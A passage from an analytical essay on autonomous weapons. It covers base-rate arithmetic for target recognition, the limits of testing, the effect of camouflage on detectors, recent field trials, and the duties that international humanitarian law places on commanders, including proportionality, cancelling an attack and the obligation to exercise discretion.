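Even if the error rates never changed, the results would differ from place to place. The numbers that follow are an illustration and not data about a real weapon. Imagine a weapon that searches for fighters. It flags 95 per cent of the fighters in view (call this s) and, wrongly, 2 per cent of the civilians (f). If fighters make up a share p of the people present, then the share of flagged people who really are fighters is

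sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The part above the line stands for the fighters whom the weapon flags, and the part below it for everyone whom it flags.

Half of the people at an isolated enemy position might be fighters. Out of 1,000 people there, the weapon flags 475 of the 500 fighters and 10 of the 500 civilians, so about 98 per cent of those flagged are fighters. In a town, perhaps one person in a hundred is a fighter. Out of 10,000 people there, the weapon flags 95 of the 100 fighters and 198 of the 9,900 civilians. About 32 per cent of those flagged are fighters, so if the weapon attacked everyone it flagged, about two in three victims would be civilians.

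The weapon is equally accurate in both places. To get back to 98 per cent in the town, its designers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, from about one civilian in 50 to one in 5,000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind of change between settings a label shift, meaning that the mix of categories changes while the members of each category look the same.

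Real systems have faced much more lopsided mixes of targets and non-targets. American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 faced nine missile attacks against 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In a civilian example, the German Federal Police tested face recognition at a Berlin railway station to find violent offenders. *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (2020) reports that the system wrongly flagged one passer-by in 150 in the first phase and one in 294 in the second. Both rates are probably well above the share of commuters who are violent offenders on a police list.

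The same arithmetic applies to the munition and the tanks it targets. In the desert, where the only vehicles belong to the enemy column, p is close to 1, so false alarms hardly matter. Around the town, p may be tiny. The makers can publish s and f but not p, because p depends on where and when the attack happens.

### How many trials are enough

Testers also have to measure the error rates, and measuring rare errors takes many trials. Suppose a weapon completes n trials without an error. If its true error rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 per cent once q exceeds about 3/n, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

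After 300 clean trials, the weapon might still make an error once in 100 attempts. Ruling out more than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and if a single error occurs, the total rises to about 4,700 trials. Showing that the imaginary weapon meets the false alarm rate it would need in the town, one civilian in 5,000, would take about 15,000 clean trials with civilians.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and representative. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists independence among eight assumptions behind military testing. Three thousand frames from one film of a tractor amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, since software that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too. Representative trials are even harder to arrange. Testers would have to sample the conditions of future use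 in roughly the right proportions, and nobody knows those proportions for a war that has not started.

### Weather, camouflage and deception

The weapon's accuracy, treated as fixed so far, also varies in practice, sometimes by a lot. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of camouflage on a detector trained on 360 ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. The team, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested the detector on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor at once. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles of the same types and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

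The score combines how well the detector finds the vehicle, marks its position and names its type, so it is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Mistaking one type for another can matter a great deal, because the types included the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90.

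Stein and colleagues also used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered slightly less than half of the loss. This method works only for camouflage that the designers know about. It worked well for branches and netting, for which such models have plenty of examples. For multi-spectral camouflage, it lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 until the team adjusted the editing model with 14 pairs of images based on real examples.

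In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military footage that nobody outside their project had seen. They filmed people, cars and armoured vehicles at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, sometimes in snow or rain or with targets partly behind trees. Of the eight families of detectors, the best scored 29.3 out of 100. On small objects filmed from the air, none reached 10 on a stricter version of the score. The task was also easier than a weapon's, since the detectors only had to mark "person" or "vehicle", without telling a tank from a bus.

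This result gives reason to doubt that detectors that perform well on ordinary pictures will also perform well on a battlefield. It does not estimate how badly real weapons perform, because the detectors had learned from civilian pictures, whereas an arms maker would add military ones, and some detectors lost points merely for leaving a gun barrel outside the box they drew. The test set also illustrates the sampling problem. Its 3,316 frames come from only 80 videos, and if each video counts as one trial, even a perfect result would have ruled out only error rates above about 4 per cent.

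An enemy can also search for a weapon's mistakes. Researchers have designed paint patterns that mislead detectors, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several of them at noon, at sunset, at night, in fog and in rain. An older detector averaged about 90 out of 100 on a vehicle with normal paint and about 64 on the same vehicle with one of the deceptive patterns, but another pattern made hardly any difference. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that disguised vehicles still misled detectors when pasted into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons.

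Hiding a tank mostly makes the munition miss it, which may harm nobody, but an enemy could in principle use similar methods to make a harmless object resemble a target. Deception also invalidates the 3/n rule, which assumes that the conditions of an attack arise by chance. Three thousand trials without a failure against ordinary paint don't show how the software would perform against a new pattern designed to defeat it.

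A system can misidentify a target even when no one is trying to deceive it. Wood notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults because of equipment shortages. A white van near the front might therefore hold ammunition, wounded soldiers or a family. ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) warns that if fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, a system could then treat all of them as lawful targets. People are also hard to classify, and Article 36 argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with the person's clothing, gestures and location. More training pictures won't help much, because a van carrying ammunition may look identical to one carrying a family.

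### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces have also tested recognition systems outdoors, but they release few numbers. Bumblebee V2 is a small American drone that uses software to recognise other drones and knocks them down. AFCEA's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* reports that an assessment of the first and second versions began at Fort Bragg in April 2026 with 25 drones. If each drone had flown one mission without failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 12 per cent under the 3/n rule.

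Reporters watched a later evaluation at Fort Benning, where Army Rangers flew the drones. According to Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026), the recognition software was still not always accurate. In one low-altitude attempt, the drone locked onto its target and then lost it. An operator explained that the software has trouble picking out a drone in front of trees and does better against blue sky, so the error rate can depend on how high the target flies. An officer reported significant improvement over nine weeks, but the pilots were also more experienced than those in the first evaluation. The task force's senior enlisted adviser wanted to repeat the exercise with novices.

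In 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones while jamming their navigation and communication signals (Military Times, *Jammed and confused*, 2025). ArcticToday, which ran the same article, reported that one company's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and that neither of the two companies did as well as the unit had expected.

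These trials are good evidence that the drones' performance depends on their surroundings. They are much weaker evidence about danger to civilians, because the testers wanted to know whether the drones would hit the right target. How often a system misses its target does not determine how often it hits bystanders.

### Updates and many weapons at once

A test result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In Ukraine, companies run small recognition models on cheap chips so that they can retrain them quickly as battlefield conditions change, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Retraining is a sensible response to new camouflage, but each time it produces software that the original testers never examined.

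An update that fixes one weakness can create another. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities, its score on images from the air rose from 18.7 to 25.8, but its score on images from the ground fell from 29.7 to 21.9. They would have missed the decline if they had tested only the views they meant to improve.

Military testers normally treat their evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* lists this as another of its eight assumptions. A weapon that keeps learning after the weapons review may change without anyone modifying it, so there may be nothing to declare. After a month on different fronts, two munitions from the same batch could differ in what they identify as a tank, and the reviewers would have approved neither version.

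A test of one munition also can't show how ten will behave together. Smoke from the first strike may blind the cameras of the others, or several munitions may dive on one tank while the rest of the column drives into the town. If all ten run the same software, they share its blind spots, so if one misidentifies a certain make of tractor, the others probably will too. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, recommends simulating whole systems because some behaviour doesn't appear when engineers test the parts separately.

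Field trials with groups of weapons have begun, but few details are public. From 27 April to 1 May 2026, US Africa Command tested a defensive swarm in California against several drones attacking together. DroneXL (2026) reports that the system tracked the attackers and its communication links held, but the command released no confirmed count of interceptions.

### What the replies leave for a person to do

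Defenders of autonomous weapons don't deny most of this, but Wood argues that an army that knows a weapon's errors can plan around them. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood thinks the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb. Test results help in this case, but only if the attacker also knows how many civilians are in the building.

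Narrow limits on use are the best of the technical replies. In the formula, if p equals 1, every person the weapon flags is a fighter, however high the false alarm rate. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* cites undersea warfare as a setting without civilians, where limited autonomous attacks on military vehicles could probably be lawful. On land, a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target in 2026 relied on a map that a human had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). That person does not have to examine each target, but only as long as the map is still correct. Article 36 adds that people inside such a zone may have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to show that they are.

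More realistic testing would let an army learn a weapon's error rates in more places and conditions. States discussed such testing in Geneva at the end of the summer. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary". Utrecht University's delegation objected to dropping the word "variable" before "environments", because a state could then test in a narrow range of settings unlike those of real operations. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), writing in *Testing the Limits* about software that suggests targets to people, would test the operators, the interface and the time pressure along with the model. These measures would make the error rates more trustworthy, but someone would still have to judge which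 of the tested conditions, if any, match the place where the munition is about to search.

Several of the same delegations supported repeating the review after each significant change. This would update the evidence about the weapon but not the evidence about the town. It may also be too slow for software that a company retrains every few weeks, unless reviewers exempt small changes, and the Chinese drone footage suggests that exempting them would be risky.

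Designers can also make the weapon hold fire at a lower level of doubt. Suppose the imaginary weapon then flagged only 70 per cent of fighters and 0.2 per cent of civilians. In the town, about 78 per cent of the people it flagged would be fighters, up from 32 per cent. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) suggests a similar safeguard for a drone that normally combines its own camera with an operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If the drone lost contact and had only its camera, it might have to withdraw.

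This depends on software being unsure when it should be. In an earlier US Air Force experiment, a targeting algorithm was right 25 per cent of the time but rated itself as right 90 per cent of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The official who described the experiment said the cause was the wrong training data. Engineers can add checks for unfamiliar inputs, but the white van would pass because white vans are familiar. Such caution reduces the need for someone who knows the situation, and it helps least when the picture is clear but misleading.

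The remaining option is better models. Article 36's 2019 dismissal of hopes for them as "imaginary techno-fixes" now looks too hasty, at least for recognising objects. Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. Models trained on this footage should cope much better with mud, smoke and netting than models trained on holiday photos. Lower error rates make p matter less. A very good model might even estimate p from the people in view, but the estimate would depend on the model's false alarm rate in that place, which is the number in doubt. It would also require facts that no camera can supply, such as a ceasefire agreed an hour ago or a school that has moved into an old barracks.

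### When the commander doesn't know either

Having a person at launch helps only if that person has such facts, and often nobody does. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations killed or injured civilians. Most resulted from human error, with decision-makers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for fighters.

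Sometimes information about a target exists but doesn't reach the people choosing it. In February 2026, on the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* calls it a likely American strike for which the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months later. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a press account of the investigation in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People were involved in choosing the target, but their information about the site was out of date.

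From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan used intelligence and reconnaissance to learn what normal civilian life looked like before an operation. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that these and other measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. This work requires staff, however, and Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

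A commander doesn't need an exact value for p. With the imaginary weapon's original error rates, at least nine out of ten flagged people would be fighters if p is above about 16 per cent. But if the commander knows only that p is between 1 and 20 per cent, the share of fighters among those flagged could be anything from 32 to 92 per cent. Someone would have to observe the town to narrow that range, because further testing of the weapon would not do so.

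## Legal duties that apply to each attack

A commander who can't tell whether 1 or 20 per cent of the people in a town are fighters has to decide whether to send someone to look, launch anyway or hold back. International humanitarian law has rules for that decision, and they are the basis of the main legal argument for a human decision at deployment. The most important are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that also requires weapons reviews. Reviewers mostly leave these rules aside, so someone has to apply them later.

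### The argument from the treaty

The argument has four premises:

1. Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from attacks that they expect to cause excessive harm.
2. They must judge these things on the information available at the time. Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The civilian harm that counts is the harm they expect, whatever happens afterwards.
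3. Proportionality compares that harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" from the attack, so nobody can make the comparison without knowing what this attack is meant to achieve.
4. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The conclusion is that someone with current knowledge of the target, its surroundings and the operation must make a decision at the deployment stage.

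The premises are existing law or very close to it. They bind the states that joined the protocol, and most also bind other states, such as the United States, as customary law. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) accepts that Article 57's precautions bind every state but rejects the argument's conclusion.

No article explicitly requires a human being to make the decision, so the conclusion that one must is an interpretation. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) nevertheless treats human assessment of the specific context as a requirement of existing law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examined how states and experts interpret who must comply with the rules, what the rules require,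 and when and where they require it. It found no general answer in the law to how much people must be involved.

### Verifying the target

Designers can do part of the verification. Some objects, such as tanks and military bases, are military by nature. Others, such as a school that houses a headquarters, become military through their location, purpose or use. The experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted were more willing to rely on technical indicators for a base than for a school. Designers can program a munition to recognize a tank, but they can't know in advance which schools will house a headquarters when the munition is used.

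Even a tank is not always a lawful target. A burnt-out wreck may still match the target profile, but destroying it brings no military advantage. Article 41 protects crew members who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It applies whenever attackers recognise the surrender or should have recognised it in the circumstances. A commander who launches a munition that can't detect surrender may therefore have difficulty complying with the article wherever surrender is likely.

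The precautions required by Article 57 depend on what is feasible, as Quéguiner notes in his review of the article. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A platoon under fire may have no time to check anything, while staff planning a two-hour search usually have more time and may also have a drone they could use to look first.

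The treaty doesn't set a maximum age for information. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the prevailing view is that the legal assessment must be made closer to the time force is used when the surroundings change quickly or civilians are likely to be present. This is also an interpretation, but it follows fairly naturally from a duty to do what is feasible.

Sometimes a person can enter facts at launch that the weapon cannot detect. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, imagines an area where daytime intelligence shows many civilians living. A weapon launched at night would not detect them asleep in their houses. Hughes suggests entering their number and location beforehand, so that the weapon treats them as present. This works well for people who stay at home asleep, but less well for people who are driving around.

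Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, so it limits when and where they may deploy autonomous ones but can't support a blanket ban.

### The same tank beside the same bus

The ICRC notes that an attack that kills civilians can still be lawful if the attackers took all feasible precautions and didn't expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison is especially hard to make at the design stage, because even a camera that shows the civilians can't show the military advantage.

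Suppose that at nine in the morning the munition finds a tank beside a bus, and its software correctly estimates that a strike would kill three passengers. The tank controls the only bridge in the area, and several hundred soldiers under artillery fire can't cross until someone destroys it. A reasonable commander could conclude that three civilian deaths would not be excessive.

By three in the afternoon, the enemy has given up the bridge and the tank is retreating. It stops in traffic beside the same bus, with the same passengers on board. The tank is still a lawful target, since soldiers don't gain protection by retreating. But destroying it would now achieve little, so three deaths would probably be excessive.

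Suppose the designers set a limit, N, and the munition attacks whenever the estimated civilian deaths are no more than N. No value of N makes it attack in the morning and hold fire in the afternoon. If N is three or more, it attacks both times, including in the afternoon, when it shouldn't. If N is two or less, it holds fire both times and leaves the soldiers stuck at the bridge.

Adding a higher limit for tanks near bridges would not solve this problem, since this bridge matters only because of what the army is trying to do that morning. If engineers had built a floating bridge a kilometre upstream, the tank might be guarding nothing of value. The munition's camera would still show the same picture, so any rule that uses only the picture must treat the two situations alike.

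A very low limit would not break the proportionality rule, because the rule forbids excessive attacks but doesn't require anyone to attack. If the designers set N at zero and the munition counted civilians perfectly, it would comply in both the morning and the afternoon. The example shows that a fixed number can't reproduce the legal judgement, but this doesn't make every weapon with a fixed number unlawful. Designers can comply with this rule by giving up some attacks that the law would allow. An army under fire at the bridge may not want to give up those attacks, and real software won't count everyone on a crowded bus correctly.

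Hughes thinks that no weapon will be able to make the proportionality judgement itself in the near or medium term. He gives the commander three options:

- use the weapon where the expected risk to civilians is negligible, and program it to cancel if anything other than a target is within the blast radius;
- restrict its autonomous operation very tightly, for example by using small munitions;
- decide how much harm would be acceptable and enter that limit into the weapon.

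The last option resembles the adjustable limits that Schmitt and Thurnher favour, and it would solve the problem in the example if the commander entered a limit of three for the morning and zero for the afternoon. But if the enemy abandons the bridge one hour into a two-hour search, the munition will keep applying the morning's limit for another hour. Someone who noticed the change could send a new limit over a radio link, if the munition had one.

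The advantage may also come from a larger plan. Britain and several other states declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. Hughes gives the example of a diversion, which commanders should judge together with the main assault it supports. Software that assesses one tank can't take into account that the strike is part of a diversion unless someone has supplied that information.

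Marco Sassòli, a legal scholar whom Hughes cites, has proposed that states move towards objective, internationally agreed measures of acceptable civilian harm, but they have not done so. Such measures would give programmers a standard, though someone would still have to enter the bridge's military value on the morning of the attack. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a paper on software that helps people choose targets, warns that armed forces are reducing complex judgements to numbers and often give humanitarian concerns less weight as a result. Internationally agreed measures would extend that trend.

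### Human judgement or lawful results

Defenders of design-stage control can accept the points about the bus and still argue that the law regulates results. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as one of two basic readings of the law. It allows armed forces to use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. Under the other reading, the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves.

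Saxon (2016) argues for human judgement in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* partly on the grounds that the treaties refer to commanders and persons. An American military code of 1863 refers to "a man". This wording is weak evidence, since the drafters knew only human decision-makers and had no reason to exclude any other kind. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, calls the human-centred approach a product of the law's history.

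Saxon's narrower and more useful claim is that humans should decide when the principles of humanity and military necessity are in tension, but need not do so for more automatic behaviour such as close combat. On this view, the need for a human decision is much clearer for a tank beside a bus than for a tank alone in the desert. But Saxon derives the claim largely from human dignity, so the wording of Article 57 is not enough to support it.

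Jensen, writing in *International Law Studies*, thinks the question should be whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law, rather than how much human control is required. He goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds that attackers must complete an analysis, but that the article doesn't require a human mind to do it. He thinks future weapons may do this analysis as well as people or better, in which case the legal standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". If machines did make fewer mistakes, insisting on human judgement could lead to more civilian deaths.

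The text partly supports him. The duties to verify targets, choose suitable weapons and refrain from excessive attacks fall on "those who plan or decide". But the text doesn't specify who must cancel an attack or who must fulfil the general duty of constant care for civilians, so the wording may allow software to do some of this.

Jensen still includes the commander, because he reads "those who plan or decide" broadly enough to cover everyone who orders an autonomous weapon into battle. At the treaty negotiations, Swiss delegates worried that the phrase would burden junior officers, as did several other delegations. Most delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat. A talk published by the IIHL (2021), an institute of humanitarian law in San Remo, likewise ties the duty to authority and practical ability rather than to rank.

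That test fits the commander of the munition, who can delay the launch, shrink the attack area or choose another weapon. It fits the programmer badly, because nobody can verify a target years before it exists. Jensen also extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve weapons. They can make lawful use easier or harder, but they can't check who would be hit in a particular attack.

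Boulanin and colleagues found that, under both readings, the user is expected to foresee whether using the weapon could have unlawful effects. They add that using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. On either reading, a person who launches the munition therefore needs current information about the place where it will be used. The readings differ over what that person may leave to the software. Jensen would let the software do whatever it can do well enough. However, today's munition can't assess proportionality well enough unless someone supplies facts about the operation.

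Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests moving parts of critical human decision-making to earlier stages, because the speed and complexity of the technology may make direct human judgement impossible. These stages run from conception and testing to acquisition and deployment. She expects the operators who fire such weapons to have little meaningful control, but thinks commanders can assess a system's reliability before they deploy it. Her argument is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring a person to approve every target than to requiring an informed decision to launch.

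The phrase "meaningful human control" can't settle the disagreement, because it leaves open what the law requires. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), one element that states have suggested is the ability to exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires.

### Cancelling an attack

The duty to cancel an attack seems to give the strongest support for requiring a human at engagement, though this is disputed. Some states and experts infer from it that a person must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that this would make ordinary fire-and-forget missiles potentially unlawful, because nobody can recall them after launch.

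Jensen takes a position between these. He accepts that some attacks, such as a shot from a field gun, are impossible to cancel once they have begun, and that the duty then ends at launch. But he also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. He regards this ability partly as a design requirement for the weapons review to check.

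Software can perform part of the duty. If a person walks into the blast radius two seconds before impact, an onboard camera may react faster than an operator, and it will still work if the enemy jams the radio. Hughes would program a weapon so that it can't proceed once it calculates that an attack is disproportionate.

Other reasons to cancel an attack become known far from the target. For example, headquarters may learn that the enemy has abandoned the bridge, or that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Because neither fact changes how the tank looks, the munition can respond only if someone sends it an order or a new limit. Software alone therefore can't fulfil this part of the duty.

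Whether an armed force must keep the ability to send that order is still a matter of interpretation. The comparison with missiles is less convincing for a weapon that searches for two hours, because an army can learn a lot in that time but almost nothing new while a shell is in flight for under a minute. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If an army has versions of the munition with and without a working radio link, it arguably has to use the version with the link around the town, unless jamming or some other military reason prevents it. An army that has only the version without the link could shorten the search instead.

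### One launch or many attacks

Article 57 applies to "attacks", so it matters how many attacks follow from one launch. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends.

The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* describes the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik's work on how to count attacks. In his example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, and eight if each target does. The institute reports that Kwik prefers to group uses of force that are close together in time and space, which gives five attacks.

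Suppose one order launches ten loitering munitions. Six destroy six tanks in a column within a minute. Fifty minutes later, a seventh hits a tank beside a farm eight kilometres away. The other three find no targets and ditch.

| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | When someone must make the legal judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Each launch order | 1 | Before launch |
| Each group of strikes close in time and place | 2 | Before launch, and again before the strike at the farm |
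| Each target | 7 | Before each of the seven strikes |

If a launch is one attack, a well-informed decision at activation is enough, apart from the continuing duty to cancel. If each target is a separate attack, and the law requires human judgement, a person must approve every strike, and the munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon. Jensen's reading could avoid that result by allowing software to make the seven judgements, if the software could make them properly.

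Some states declared that they would weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, so they evidently thought that an attack could be larger than a single strike. That counts against treating each target separately. But Article 51 of the treaty prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separated military objectives in a town as one objective. A commander who regards a whole town as one target because there are tanks in seven different streets comes close to doing this. The prohibition may not apply directly, because the munitions aim at individual tanks. Boulanin and colleagues leave the question open.

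Autonomous weapons can also be compared with landmines to help decide when an attack begins. A later treaty on mines treats placing a mine as using it, and the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is probably activating it. Alternatively, an attack might begin when it directly endangers someone, which could be when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a possible target or when it selects that target for a strike. The United States suggested in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. If so, the main duties could begin after launch, when perhaps no person is in a position to perform them.

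Even the broadest reading constrains commanders. If the launch of ten munitions is one attack, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm from all ten together. Software that allows one civilian death per strike could allow ten deaths in total. Nobody has weighed those ten deaths against the military advantage of the whole operation unless the commander did so before launch.

The organisation Article 36 (2015) warned that greater autonomy could broaden the concept of an attack so far that human control would become meaningless. It argued that people must apply the legal rules to each attack, and that each attack must be limited in time and space. This is an interpretation of the law, and Boulanin and colleagues note that states have not clearly said how far a weapon may travel or how large its target area may be within a single attack.

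Grouping strikes by time and place seems the most plausible reading. It allows for attacks on several targets without treating everything after a launch as one event. On that reading, activation can be enough for a ten-minute search of a road where the commander knows a tank column is moving. It is unlikely to be enough for two hours over 100 square kilometres around a town, where the last strike may have little connection with the first.

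### The right to life

The European Court of Human Rights has held, in cases about Russian and Turkish operations, that human rights law also requires states to plan operations to minimise the use of lethal force as far as possible. This duty can protect the intended targets as well as bystanders, whereas humanitarian law generally allows attacks on enemy fighters.

Hughes uses the court's judgments to add detail to the duties in Article 57. He concludes that commanders should choose their methods based on the circumstances at the time, and must be able to show that there were military targets before using munitions in a populated area. In his view, a commander could not send an autonomous weapon into such an area in the hope that it would find a target, but would already have to know that the intended target was there. That would rule out a speculative search around the town, even if the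 munition's software rarely made mistakes.

This argument is weaker as the basis for a general rule in war. States disagree about how human rights law applies during armed conflict, and some reject using it to require human involvement in decisions to use force. The court's judgments bind only the states under its jurisdiction, and the cases concern ordinary weapons. The duty to plan carefully also supports requiring a human decision before launch more clearly than it supports requiring human approval of each target. Boutin adds that human rights obligations apply while states are developing a weapon, so they also support better control at the design stage.

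### The Martens clause

The last legal argument relies on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons without sufficient human control would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the organization holds that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack. It also cites objections from governments, experts and members of the public as evidence of public conscience.

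Opponents reply, much as Arkin does, that a machine without emotions might harm fewer civilians. Kurosaki argues on this basis that if the clause's purpose is to protect people, it could support the use of autonomous weapons that reduce civilian harm. Public opinion is also not unanimous, and it is unclear which public counts or how to measure its conscience.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause is an independent source of law or moral guidance. Switzerland has taken the more modest view that an action isn't legal just because no treaty explicitly prohibits it. That view doesn't settle what kind of human decision the clause requires, or at what stage. The clause also applies only where treaties leave a gap. Someone who thinks Article 57 already requires human judgement hardly needs the clause, and someone who thinks Article 57 deliberately leaves the method open may see no gap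 to fill.

### Proposals for new rules

The ICRC (2026) has called on states to urgently adopt new binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Boulanin and colleagues note that it has also proposed allowing these weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature. This would permit attacks on tanks but not on a school that houses a headquarters. Article 57 contains no such limit on autonomous weapons.

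The ICRC can consistently hold that existing law already requires human assessments and that states need new rules, because much of what that law requires is disputed. A commander who plans a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres and a legal adviser who objects to it can both cite Article 57. A new treaty could set a maximum area and duration, and both could check the plan against those limits before launch.

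## The argument that discretion may not be fixed in advance

The commander who plans the two-hour search could tell the legal adviser that people have already made the hard judgements. Somebody set the limit of one civilian death per tank, as Schmitt and Thurnher suggest, and the munition only applies it. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) give the most direct reply in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*. They can accept that a person made the judgement, but they object that the person made it before there was a case to judge.

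Discretion here means the freedom the law leaves an official to decide a case either way. Eliav Lieblich presented the argument to states in Geneva in April 2016, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, because he thought the debate was making no progress. People who judge autonomous weapons by their results have to guess what future technology will do. People who object in principle have to accept that more civilians may die to keep machines out of the decision, and they appeal to justice and due process without explaining why those ideas apply in war.

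### War as a form of government

Lieblich concedes that for a long time those ideas did not apply. Under the American military code of 1863, the citizens of an enemy country were part of the enemy and had to expect the hardships of war. He thinks this view may have been tenable when most wars were between states of similar strength. He argues that an advanced army now usually fights an armed group in a territory where no government can protect the residents. The army decides what happens to those residents much as a public authority would, so it owes them some of what an authority owes the people it governs.

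Lieblich adds that a state may not treat foreign civilians in ways it would never treat its own. A 1995 European Union directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. He doubts that states may let a computer decide whether to kill a foreigner if they protect their own citizens from automated decisions about loans. The directive allowed exceptions, so it isn't very strong evidence.

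An authority with power over individuals has to consider each decision in light of its purpose and the people it affects. Lieblich finds a similar duty in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. In his reading, commanders and their subordinates must keep exercising discretion until someone pulls the trigger. He uses administrative law to interpret both "constant care" and the human rights rule against arbitrary killing.

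Administrative law forbids officials to bind their discretion by settling a decision in advance, because they could then no longer consider the individual case. Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule. First, respect for the individual requires the state to consider a person's own situation when that person's life is at stake, and a fixed program can't do so. Second, nobody can foresee every complicated situation, so officials who never adjust will decide badly in the long run, even if a rigid rule sometimes works well. Lieblich thinks an autonomous weapon can't make such adjustments after launch because it follows algorithms that people wrote beforehand. He calls this "bound discretion".

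### The gas cylinders

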